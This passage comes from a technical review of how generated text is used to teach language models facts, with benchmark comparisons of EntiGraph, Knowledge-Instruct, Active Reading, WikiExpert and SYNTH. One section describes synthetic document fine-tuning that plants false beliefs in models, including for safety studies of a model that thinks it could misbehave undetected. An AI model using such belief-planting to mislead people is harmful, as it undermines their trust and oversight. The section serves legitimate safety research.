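EntiGraph helped less with harder material. Yang's thesis, *Continually self-improving AI*, reports a test on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, totaling 124,000 tokens. With up to 32 million generated tokens, about 260 times the original text, accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87%, a third of the gain on QuALITY.

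### Why more text keeps helping

Accuracy on QuALITY rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generated tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which knowledge consists of links between entities. A model trained on the source learns only the links that the source states. At each step, the generator picks two entities at random, and if a chain of stated links connects them, it writes out how the first relates to everything along the chain. After t steps, the share of all possible links that the trained model knows is roughly

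share known = p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links stated directly in the source, and C is the further share that chains can reach. The reachable links fall into groups. Group k has size μ(k), and one step has a chance aₖ of covering a given link in it. The generator soon covers the links that lie on many chains, but others take much longer, so the curve rises steeply at first, then grows with the logarithm of t, and finally levels off.

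If a set of documents covers 1,000 entities and links each one to two others on average, it directly links only 0.2% of the possible pairs, but chains of links connect about 63% of them. Text that states these indirect connections can therefore teach a model something that the documents never state in one place, without adding outside information.

The formula fits the measured curve well, but that is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The simplified model learns a link after seeing it stated once, while real models need to see it stated many times. Generating 350 tokens for each source token also repeats every fact, and Gaber and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of exposures even without chains.

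### With the documents at hand

Most developers would give the model a search system instead of training it. In the table above, search added 20.9 points to the score of Llama without extra training, and training on EntiGraph text gave 80% of that gain without the model looking up any documents. Using both gave a score 2.25 points higher than search alone, so the stored knowledge still helped a little.

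Search would probably work better here with a stronger model. The system found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but the small Llama model still got 40% of them wrong, while GPT-4 got only 14% wrong with the whole article in its prompt. So most of the small model's errors came from reading the text poorly. A developer with a strong model and enough room in the prompt would do better to put the documents there.

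### Are the entity pairs necessary?

*SPA* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) replaced EntiGraph's two steps with seven fixed prompts that ask the generator, for example, to explain the key concepts, write a case study, or stage a discussion between two readers. On the QuALITY questions, with the same amount of text and the same Llama model, SPA scored 57.03%, EntiGraph 56.22%, and plain question-and-answer pairs 52.33%. The EntiGraph score is the original result, which used text generated by GPT-4 Turbo. SPA used the cheaper gpt-oss-120b, which produced worse training text in a direct comparison, so SPA's advantage as a method is probably larger than its small lead.

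Only 27 million tokens of question-and-answer pairs written by GPT-4 Turbo did better than EntiGraph. The graph of entities is evidently one good way to get varied text, but simple prompts can also produce it.

SPA's accuracy rose from 52.26% at 27 million tokens to 57.03% at 455 million, or about 4 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, matching the 60.35% that the untrained Llama reached with search would take about 3 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the length of the source.

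Short factual passages are easier. Tang and colleagues took 200 passages from SQuAD and had Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters write its own training text about them. After 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the passages, it answered 91.27% of the questions from memory, up from 31.31%. The untrained model scored 91.38% with the passages in front of it. The model had in effect learned everything it could have read in them, at a cost that would be hard to repeat for a large collection. (The next section covers attempts to teach a model all of Wikipedia.)

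### Knowledge-Instruct: one fact at a time

*Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) produces short statements, whereas EntiGraph produces essays. GPT-4o mini lists the entities in a document, extracts facts about each one in several passes, rewrites each fact so that it names its subject, removes duplicates and paraphrases the rest. A template then turns each version into an instruction and an answer, such as "Tell me a fact about" a company, followed by the fact. The model being taught trains on these pairs together with general instruction data, so it doesn't need a separate stage afterwards to restore its ability to chat.

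The team tested this on 23 invented companies, each with an overview, a product catalogue and a financial report. They also used obscure PopQA questions and news questions that require several articles to answer. All questions were open-ended. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training text | Invented companies | Obscure PopQA questions | News questions | News questions, with the articles |
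|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 13.2 | 22.4 | 70.7 |
| Raw documents | 4.2 | 40.5 | 45.0 | 66.1 |
| 100 paraphrases of each document | 17.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| EntiGraph method | 53.5 | 73.4 | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8 | 76.8 | 56.5 | 80.0 |

Raw documents added 27 points on PopQA but only 4 on the invented companies. The model had probably seen the PopQA facts in pre-training, so the documents strengthened weak memories, whereas the companies were new to it. A test on public facts can therefore make a teaching method look better than it is.

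Knowledge-Instruct has a large lead on the company questions, but the comparison favours it. The questions test single facts, which is also how Knowledge-Instruct teaches the material. The EntiGraph model also went through instruction tuning after learning the documents, and it had answered the company questions considerably better before that tuning.

Accuracy on the company questions levelled off at about three paraphrases of each fact. The extracted facts covered the documents well, since GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the questions with the full documents in its prompt and 95.5% with only the list of facts.

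### How many versions of a news story?

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used a still smaller set of 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose pre-training data ended in 2022, and asked it 468 questions about the articles. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly. Accuracy kept rising as the team added 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 rewritten versions of each article. When they used all four WRAP prompts to write the new versions, accuracy came within a few points of the score reached when the right article was in the prompt.

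Most of the advantage came from the prompt that writes questions and answers, although the team credits the variety of the prompts. Without that prompt, the other three did no better than plain paraphrasing. GPT-4o wrote both these training questions and the test, which may have made them alike. When Llama 2 wrote its own training text, leaving out the questions mattered less, and its paraphrases worked as well as GPT-4o's.

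Training on more versions also caused more forgetting. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose after a little training, then fell as the number of tokens grew, consistent with the drawbacks of fine-tuning on new facts. Putting a retrieved news article into the prompt lowered these scores more than most of the training did, but general science questions don't require a news search.

### Questions teach more than translations

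Question-and-answer text does well in all these comparisons. To isolate its effect, Jan, Ali and colleagues (*Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, 2025) fine-tuned models on the same 126 facts about events of 2024, each written in four formats, and then asked reworded questions about each fact.

| Training task | Facts retained |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about the fact | 48% |
| Fill in a missing word or phrase | 32% |
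| Convert the fact into structured data (JSON) | 20% |
| Translate the fact from French into English | 17% |

Most of the models could answer 5 to 10% of the questions before any training, so translation taught them very little. (The 48% is the reported average; the five models with separate results average 53%.) Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to deeper "cognitive engagement". A simpler explanation is that the model can translate a French sentence about a Nobel Prize by copying the winner's name without storing it, whereas a question leaves the name out, so the model can lower its loss only by learning it.

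The test questions probably also favoured the models trained on questions. These models scored only 21 to 30% on questions that required applying a fact more broadly.

### Teaching a claim that no one has made

The same technique works when the documents are fictional. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat some claim as true, even if it is false, and another model trains on them as ordinary text. Safety researchers might use a false claim to see how a model behaves when it wrongly thinks it could misbehave without being caught, or to replace dangerous knowledge with errors.

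Teaching a model a new claim takes a lot of text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a separate model for each of 25 facts and trained each model on 10,000 documents in a single pass. This shows that text added after pre-training can teach a claim that was absent from the original corpus, which supports the exposure reading. It doesn't show that one model could learn millions of facts this way.

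A model might repeat a planted claim without treating it as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested for three signs of belief. The first two were whether the claim affected the model's reasoning on related matters, such as rough estimates several steps removed from it, and whether the model maintained the claim when directly challenged. The third, measured with probes, was whether the model represented the claim internally like facts it learned in pre-training. Training on synthetic documents often produced all three signs, whereas stating the claim in the prompt or editing the weights directly did not. Claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

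In *Believe It or Not*, Llama rated the documents for many subjects as very likely machine-written before it was trained on them, but the training still changed what it said about the world. Revising the documents to make them more realistic barely changed the ratings.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also tried a cheaper method, training one model to accept any facts in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but when argued with over several turns, the model gave up claims from its prompt more easily than claims it had learned from documents. How firmly a model holds a claim also depends on how researchers measure it. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* replicates some of Anthropic's results but argues that models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than clear-cut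 beliefs that can be checked.

Developers may use synthetic documents to teach more than isolated facts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage between pre-training and the fine-tuning that shapes a model's conduct. In this stage, the model is trained on documents that discuss its specification, the text that describes how its developer wants it to behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were trained on documents about different specifications.

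### Claims that the source does not make

The main objection to generated text is that the generator may add claims that are not in its source document. The results on planted facts make this objection more serious, because a model trained on enough consistent statements of a false claim can come to treat it as true, even if it can tell that a machine wrote the statements.

Yang's thesis checks 150 randomly chosen sentences of the EntiGraph text against the articles. About 53% were subjective, such as a remark that the interplay of enamel and fluoride is telling. The articles supported 94.4% of the rest, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.9 to 98.6%. That leaves about four unsupported sentences, or 2 to 3% of the 150. At that rate, a corpus of 455 million tokens would contain several hundred thousand unsupported sentences.

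Errors in the generated texts may still do little harm. The source is in the prompt every time the generator writes about it, so correct facts are repeated across many texts, while a slip in one text is unlikely to recur in the next. Wang and colleagues likewise found that leaving out their check against the source did little visible damage. The danger is greater when a generator misreads a passage the same way each time, because the error is then repeated as often as a fact. A random sample of 150 sentences is too small to find such errors. The thesis also warns that its articles are fairly simple and that a generator may invent more when it writes about a complex document such as a research paper.

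The subjective half is harder to judge. The thesis argues that understanding a text includes making reasonable interpretations of it, an assumption behind essay questions in literature exams. But these interpretations come from the generator, and the trained model may attribute them to the article.

Developers can't simply forbid additions, because some of them are useful. Tang and colleagues tell their generator to stick strictly to the text, but in one of their seven prompts they ask it for consequences the text doesn't state. When they trained on the output of one prompt at a time, that prompt gave the best result on SQuAD, 85.52%. Training on the output of all seven gave 87.68%.

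## Studying all of Wikipedia: Active Reading and WikiExpert

Tang and colleagues generated thousands of tokens per source token to teach a model 200 short passages. Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta had already tried something similar with all of Wikipedia, generating about 167,000 tokens for each of 6 million articles (*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, 2025). In their method, the generator chooses the prompts.

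### One article, several study texts

Active Reading has two steps:

1. A model receives an article and a prompt asking for strategies, specific to that article, that would help someone learn and remember everything in it.
2. For each strategy, the model receives the article again with an instruction to apply that strategy to it.

The texts from the second step become training data. Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with the article on the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, whose 2010 winner is the subject of a SimpleQA question.

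| Strategy from the first step | What the model wrote in the second |
|---|---|
| Make a timeline of the recipients and look for patterns | A list by year, starting with Lawrence J. Fogel in 2006 |
| Make a song or rhyme out of the names | A verse that begins "In two thousand six, Lawrence Fogel won the prize" |
| Associate the recipients with familiar people or events | A note that John J. Hopfield (2009) is associated with the Hopfield network |

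The timeline puts the year before the name, while the association puts the name before the year. Together they train the model to recall the fact in both directions, which the experiments with invented biographies showed to be necessary. The association also uses information about Hopfield from the generator's own training, so the text is based on the article but can contain claims from outside it.

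The first step has two versions. The general version uses the prompt described above. The task-specific prompt mentions a trivia competition and asks the model to write questions covering every piece of information in the article, then suggest a way to memorise each kind of information. Across many articles, the model's strategies included paraphrasing, question writing and concept maps, which other methods prescribe in advance.

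### A test on a thousandth of Wikipedia

For 3,449 of the SimpleQA questions, at least one reference document is a Wikipedia article. Lin and colleagues took those articles, about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and generated roughly 4 billion words from them with each method. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on each set, with 10% ordinary web text mixed in. They did the same with the company filings behind FinanceBench, a test of questions about listed companies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

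| Training text | SimpleQA (Wikipedia questions) | FinanceBench (finding information) | FinanceBench (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
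| Paraphrases, questions and Active Reading | 66.7 | 64.5 | 26.1 |
| None, with the documents in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |
| None, 70-billion-parameter Llama with the documents | 90.6 | 92.5 | 57.4 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the model trained with Active Reading matched the score of its base model with the right article in the prompt, but the larger, instruction-tuned Llama answered 90.6% correctly when given the articles. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, even the small model did much better with the documents than any trained model without them. Lin and colleagues note that models using good search systems score close to models given the right documents.

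The result took more than a million generated words for each test question, and the training set contained only the articles that the questions came from. As Lin and colleagues point out, every mainstream model has already been trained on Wikipedia several times during pre-training, so some of the gain probably comes from strengthening weak memories. For each method they report the best of ten checkpoints, which slightly inflates the scores of all the trained models.

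The facts came from the articles, so the generator didn't need more knowledge than the model being trained. The small model scored 66.3% after training on study texts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 62.3% after training on texts from the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Variety and coverage

Lin and colleagues checked whether Active Reading scored higher simply because its texts included more of the answers. For 100 of the questions, a language model judged whether the texts generated from the right article contained the answer. With 75 texts per article, most of the questions were answerable whatever the method. Generated question-answer pairs covered the most questions, yet they led to a score 15 to 18 points below Active Reading's.

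The methods differed more in how varied their texts were. Lin and colleagues measured this with self-BLEU, which compares each generated text with the others from the same article and counts the short word sequences they share. Paraphrases and question-and-answer texts overlapped heavily even when there were few of them. Active Reading's texts overlapped less, and those from its task-specific version overlapped least.

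This is a correlation across four methods, and it doesn't explain why generated questions scored 22 points higher than paraphrases when both were repetitive. The coverage test counted an answer as present even if it appeared only once, although a model may need dozens of exposures to learn it.

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of variety more cleanly by teaching models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Models trained on the same statement in two formats could often repeat a fact but not use it, for example to say whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Their score was 26 to 28 points higher when graders accepted a restatement of the fact as an answer. With 24 varied examples per fact, this gap was 3 to 4 points. Training longer on the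 repeated statement didn't reliably help, but 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

Varied training texts are not enough if the model learns little from some of them. Tang and colleagues tested the general version of Active Reading on the 200 SQuAD passages, where it scored 90.25%, compared with 89.63% for generated questions and 86.86% for paraphrases. Active Reading's texts were the most varied, or tied for the most varied, on all four of the team's measures, but the team's own seven fixed prompts scored a point higher. On the long articles and stories of QuALITY, Active Reading scored 51.75%, slightly below plain questions and 5 points below the seven prompts.

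To find out why, they took five of the QuALITY documents and trained a separate model on the text each strategy produced. Many of the strategies the generator suggested barely improved on the base model, and some made it worse. QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts, where a rhyme about names and dates is unlikely to help, so this result may not apply to trivia questions. It does suggest that a few carefully written prompts can replace the first step of Active Reading.

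### More articles, worse recall

Lin and colleagues got a good result on 0.1% of Wikipedia, but the model's score on the same questions fell substantially when they added study texts for enough other articles to make the set 4 or 16 times as large. Even the larger set covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. The runs had the same number of steps, so with the largest set the model saw each tested article about a sixteenth as often, which probably explains part of the drop.

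The team then raised the learning rate from 0.00001, a typical rate for fine-tuning, to 0.0003, which is closer to pre-training. They thought the low rate left the model too little freedom to store so many new facts. Because the higher rate also damaged what the model could already do, they increased the share of ordinary pre-training text. This time every run included the same 5,000 steps' worth of text about the tested articles, about 21 billion tokens, while the amount of other text increased from run to run.

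| Text about the tested articles | Text about other Wikipedia articles | Ordinary pre-training text | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 26 billion |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 52 billion |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 105 billion |
| 10% | 45% | 45% | 210 billion |
| 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 419 billion |
| 2.5% | 48.75% | 48.75% | 839 billion |

With little other text in the mix, the model did worse on the tested questions than a model fine-tuned in the old way on the tested articles alone. It also did worse on Natural Questions and on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. All three scores recovered as the amount of other text increased. In the longest run, the model scored about the same as the fine-tuned model on the tested questions, although it had trained on 39 times as many tokens about other subjects as about the tested articles.

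The experiment can't show which change caused the recovery. The amount of ordinary text, the amount of generated text about other articles and the total number of steps all increased together, and no run on this scale used the low learning rate. The model may also have recovered simply because it had longer to repair the initial damage.

### The best learning rate depends on the mixture

However, 0.0003 is not always a good learning rate. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) continued the pre-training of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on recent web pages at nine learning rates, then tested it with questions about the news. The model's factual score peaked at 0.00003 and collapsed at 0.0003, although its average on 13 general tests was still rising at that rate. Across several models and settings, about 0.6 previously right answers were lost for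 every additional right answer.

The safe learning rate was even lower when the training text was narrow. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), some of the Meta researchers taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each training step with paraphrases of a single fact. Full fine-tuning at learning rates above 0.000005 broke the model, and even the best run cut its score on Natural Questions by 89%. The drop was only 11% when they used a model with a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new fact used far more than ordinary text did.

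The learning rate of 0.0003 probably worked for Active Reading because each step averaged over 4.2 million tokens on many subjects, so no single fact could change the weights much, and because the model had 200,000 steps to recover in the longest run. *AFCS* trained its models at about a fifteenth of this rate.

### Why ordinary text might help

Web pages rarely mention the Frank Rosenblatt Award, so it is not obvious why training on them should help a model remember who won it. In the small test, leaving out the 10% of ordinary web text raised the score by a couple of points.

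Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary text may restore a general ability the model needs to answer questions. Scores on Natural Questions and HellaSwag fell and recovered along with scores on the tested questions, which supports this. But the models at the low point still gave sensible answers of the right kind. Asked for the 2010 winner of the award, the model from the 40% run named Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in another year and appears in the same article. Mixing up the award's winners looks more like interference between related facts than a lost ability.

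Ordinary text also protects old knowledge by restating it. In the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used, 60 to 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls, and five of their six models improved even on questions about events before their original training data ended. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason, based on a single-layer model. Training moves the links between words and answers towards their frequencies in the training text. A penalty on changing the weights slows this movement but doesn't change where it ends. Mixing in old data does, and a small share makes a large difference. The old data can even be synthetic, since the paper's method has the pre-trained model write it. This explanation accounts well for the recovery on Natural Questions, but less well for better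 recall of the award.

Lin and colleagues also wonder whether ordinary text makes a model more receptive to new facts, and point to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. Kim and colleagues treat a feed-forward layer as a store of memory vectors and measure how evenly the model uses them:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

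Here pᵢ is vector i's share of total use in the layer, and the team adds up H over all layers. A high H means the model uses many vectors. In the OLMo models, H fell steadily during pre-training. When the team took checkpoints from different points in pre-training and trained them further on medical abstracts with invented facts inserted, the later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. Making idle vectors more active improved both learning and retention, although not to the level of an earlier checkpoint with the same H.

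This supports the stage reading, though it is hard to reconcile with Chang and colleagues' finding that models at different points in pre-training gained about the same from a new passage. But H fell while the models were training on the same kind of varied text that is supposed to restore it, so adding more of that text should not reverse the fall by itself. The higher learning rate is more likely to reverse it, since the late checkpoints come from the part of pre-training where the rate is lowest.

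The explanation with the most direct experimental support is that later training does less damage to what a model has already learned when that training is varied. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the ten later facts with repeated statements, the model could answer 8 to 9% of the questions about the first fact. When they used varied examples instead, it could answer 44 to 48%. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. If the same holds for Wikipedia, ordinary text would help because it is varied, and varied generated text might help in the same way. Lin and colleagues always used equal amounts of ordinary text and text about other articles, so we can't use their runs to test this.

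### WikiExpert-8B

For the final model, the team applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles. They mixed the resulting trillion tokens with a trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training text and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the mixture four times, or 8 trillion tokens in all. They gave no extra weight to the articles that SimpleQA's questions are based on. The table compares this model with its base model and larger models of the time.

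| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 9.1 | 33.2 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 236 billion | 10.2 | 38.6 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert beat a model with 50 times as many parameters on obscure facts, even though factual knowledge usually increases with model size. It also gained 16 points on SimpleQA, compared with 2 for the smaller *AFCS* model. The amount of training probably explains most of this difference, since WikiExpert processed 200 times as many tokens of generated Wikipedia text, or about 12,800 per fact.

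WikiExpert still answered at most 30% of the 3,449 questions with a Wikipedia source, even assuming that all its correct answers were to those questions. That is less than half the score of the model that had studied only the relevant articles. By a rough count, WikiExpert trained on 0.7 million generated tokens per article, compared with 1.6 million in the small test. It also had to fit all of Wikipedia into weights that may barely have room for it.

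The gains on the other two tests were small, and WikiExpert stayed 10 to 14 points behind the largest Llama. The answers in Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, so the generated text should have contained most of them, but the questions tend to concern well-known subjects that already appeared many times in the base model's training data. The *AFCS* text had also helped little on such subjects.

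WikiExpert also scored lower than its base model on GSM8K, a school mathematics test (48.6, down from 54.4), and on MBPP, a test of short Python programs (39.4, down from 48.0). On seven of the other eight general tests, it stayed within 1.5 points of the base model. The added pre-training text may have contained less mathematics and code than Llama's original corpus.

### A substitute for original text?

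WikiExpert is the strongest evidence so far that generated text can teach a model obscure facts on a large scale, but three features of the experiment limit what it shows about replacing original text. Meta had already pre-trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which taught it English and at least a faint version of many Wikipedia facts. Half of the added training text was also ordinary text. The generated half was based entirely on articles written by people, so the method increased the model's exposure to facts that someone had already recorded.

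The large gain was also limited to the kind of facts Wikipedia records. To get the same improvement in medicine or law, a developer would have to collect the documents and generate text from them in similar quantities. Repeating this for each field would be expensive, because the added training was more than half as long as Llama's original pre-training.

No full-scale control trained on raw Wikipedia articles and ordinary text for 8 trillion tokens. Plain repetition would probably not have done as well, since it scored 15.9% in the small test, against 66.3% for Active Reading. More web text alone would probably not have been enough either. Öncel and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 6 billion tokens of recent educational pages, then tested it on true-or-false questions about later news. Training changed 16.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 14.2% from right to wrong. However,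 they used far fewer tokens and tested different facts.

The result partly supports both readings of the claim about pre-training. A model learned a great many facts after its original pre-training, as the exposure reading predicts. But this worked at scale only once the later training resembled pre-training, with a high learning rate, trillions of tokens and a broad mixture of text.

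## Pre-training on text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles: SYNTH

WikiExpert learned from generated text only after ordinary pre-training. The French company Pleias, with researchers at several universities, instead trained models from random weights on generated text alone, which directly tests whether such text can replace the original corpus altogether. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the results. The generated corpus, called SYNTH, started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, under 1% of the English edition.

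### From one passage to a hundred questions

Most of the source articles, or seeds, come from Wikipedia's list of 50,000 "vital articles", which its editors consider the most important and sort into five levels. Pleias used every section of the top 10,000 articles but only the opening summary of the other 40,000. It added 8,698 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps found in early tests, along with 3,727 Wikibooks pages, mostly about cooking. The seeds total about 80 million tokens.

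Pleias turned each seed passage into training text in three steps:

1. A query model receives the passage and writes a question or request about it.
2. A search program finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the seeds.
3. An answer model receives the query and both passages, and writes out some reasoning followed by an answer.

Pleias did this about 100 times for every passage. The new model trains on the query, reasoning and answer but not on the passages, so it has to store the facts.

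When Pleias prompted one large model with rotating instructions, the queries varied little in phrasing and format, as the developers of phi-1 had also found. Pleias therefore fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to follow randomly drawn settings for the type of query, its difficulty, the user, the language, the style and the kind of answer. For a passage on the Roman general Scipio Africanus, one draw might produce an expert's request to compare him with Hannibal, and another a simple question in French about when he lived.

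For 20% of the queries, the right response is to decline, correct the question or hedge. A question about Scipio's tanks, for instance, calls for a correction. Without such examples, a model trained on the corpus would learn to answer every query confidently. The reasoning also contains symbols that mark claims as certain or uncertain.

The finished corpus has almost 80 billion tokens, about 1,000 for each seed token. Some of the text is for training models on other tasks, including arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied passages. About 20% is in languages other than English. According to *SYNTH* (2025), the post that announced the first version, Pleias left out code because including it would have delayed the release.

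### Four models and one training stage

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes through SYNTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monad | 56 million | 180 billion | About 2.3 |
| Baguettotron-350M | 321 million | 200 billion | About 2.5 |
| Baguettotron-600M | 594 million | 158 billion | About 2 |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 13.2 billion (1.05 billion active) | 50 billion | About 0.6 |

Pleias trained all four models by next-token prediction, with no supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning afterwards. The corpus consists of queries and answers, so the models can hold a simple exchange as soon as pre-training ends.

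Baguettotron-600M trained on about 2.7 million tokens per seed article, counting all the tasks, nearly four times as many as WikiExpert. It probably also had more than enough capacity to store the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's guess about Wikipedia and textbooks implies less than 0.7 bits per word, or around 40 million bits for the seed text, about 7% of what the model could hold at 1 bit per parameter. The choice of seeds should therefore limit what this model knows more than its size does.

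The mixture-of-experts model, Baguettotron-MoE, reached the same training loss as Baguettotron-600M after training on a third as many tokens, as expected of a larger model.

### The same model trained on other text

To separate the effect of the text from that of the architecture, the team trained two more 600-million-parameter models for the same number of steps. One trained on English Wikipedia (about 9 billion tokens, repeated 17 times) and the other on about 130 billion tokens of educational PDFs. Neither could give valid answers to multiple-choice questions at first, so the team fine-tuned both on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions.

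| Pre-training text | Fine-tuning | 22 multiple-choice tests (%) | 8 open-ended tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | Yes | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | No | 42.2 | 24.3 |
| SYNTH without the reasoning | No | 41.8 | 22.0 |

The model trained on SYNTH leads by 16 to 17 points on the multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on the open-ended ones. But the other two models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They had barely learned to take multiple-choice tests, so those scores are weak evidence of what facts they had stored. The open-ended results are more informative, though some of those tests measure truthfulness or the handling of conflicting sources instead of memory.

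The Wikipedia model's training data included nearly all the articles behind SYNTH, so its low scores are consistent with earlier evidence that models learn poorly from plain repetition. But its training was also spread over more than 100 times as many articles, most of them irrelevant to tests of general knowledge, so choosing the right articles may have helped SYNTH as much as rewriting them did. Baguettotron-600M also took more compute, at 2,379 GPU-hours compared with 945 and 1,019 for the other two models. Its total includes a quarter of the GPU-hours used to generate the corpus, which four models shared.

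Neither comparison text was a filtered web crawl, which developers normally use. Niklaus and colleagues did compare SYNTH with web crawls. They trained on 21 billion tokens of each corpus, with the same small model and tests that they used for their rewriting prompts.

| Training text | Average of 12 tests | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 13.77 | 13.76 | 9.25 |
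| FineWeb pages with the lowest educational ratings | 8.83 | 10.83 | 8.95 |
| SYNTH | 10.03 | 6.07 | 4.71 |
| Cosmopedia (generated textbooks) | 10.33 | 2.34 | 6.85 |

This test put SYNTH at a disadvantage because the model saw only about a quarter of the corpus and had to continue a text after three examples, whereas SYNTH trains a model to reason first and then answer in a chat. But the format alone is unlikely to explain why SYNTH scored less than half as high as DCLM on TriviaQA, and lower than even the web pages that a classifier had rated worst. Cosmopedia, an open imitation of phi-1.5's generated textbooks, scored even lower on TriviaQA.

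The SYNTH models did well against finished open models for the amount of text they were trained on. They trailed the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, by 4.7 points on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 on the open-ended ones. They fell much further behind on ARC-Challenge (school science) and GeoBench (geography and earth science), which the team attributes to the limited set of seeds.

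On closed-book tests, Baguettotron-600M correctly answered 24.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, 10.0% in PopQA and 1.9% in SimpleQA. The version trained on text without reasoning scored only half a point lower on average over five closed-book tests, but 9 points lower on TruthfulQA and 10 points lower on questions about nuclear science.

### Facts about the seed articles

For its main test of factual knowledge, the team asked each model "What do you know about X?", where X was the subject of one of 500 seed articles. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split each reply into single facts, compared them with the source, and labelled each one supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Precision is the share of facts labelled supported, leaving out the inconclusive ones.

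| Model | Training tokens | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monad, 56M | 180 billion | 16.3 | 21.7 | 42.9 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 4 trillion | 26.0 | 16.0 | 61.8 |
| Baguettotron-350M | 200 billion | 32.4 | 17.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 36 trillion | 31.1 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 5 trillion | 27.3 | 8.0 | 77.4 |
| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 42.1 | 11.0 | 79.3 |
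| OLMoE, 7B (1B active) | 5.1 trillion | 33.1 | 7.0 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16B (2.8B active) | 2 trillion | 36.9 | 7.6 | 82.9 |
| Baguettotron-MoE, 13B (1B active) | 50 billion | 46.0 | 10.3 | 81.7 |

Baguettotron-600M did far better than a Qwen 3 model of about the same size, and slightly better than a Phi model six times as large. The team writes that its models had the highest precision in every size group, but among the mixture-of-experts models, Baguettotron-MoE was about a point behind the other two, which is within the margin of error. It used 40 to 100 times fewer training tokens than they did.

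The test favours SYNTH because every subject in the test came from the seeds. Each SYNTH model had trained on many texts about each seed passage, while the web-trained models' data covered the same subjects among millions of others.

The reference text probably favours SYNTH too. For these subjects, the judge checked replies against the seed passages, which for most articles include only the opening summary. A true statement from further down the article would count as inconclusive, and web-trained models are more likely to make such statements. OLMoE's results suggest that this matters, since its share of supported facts rose from 33% on the seed articles to 42% on 600 other articles for which the judge had the full text. Precision is the fairer measure because it leaves out inconclusive facts.

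### Facts about other articles

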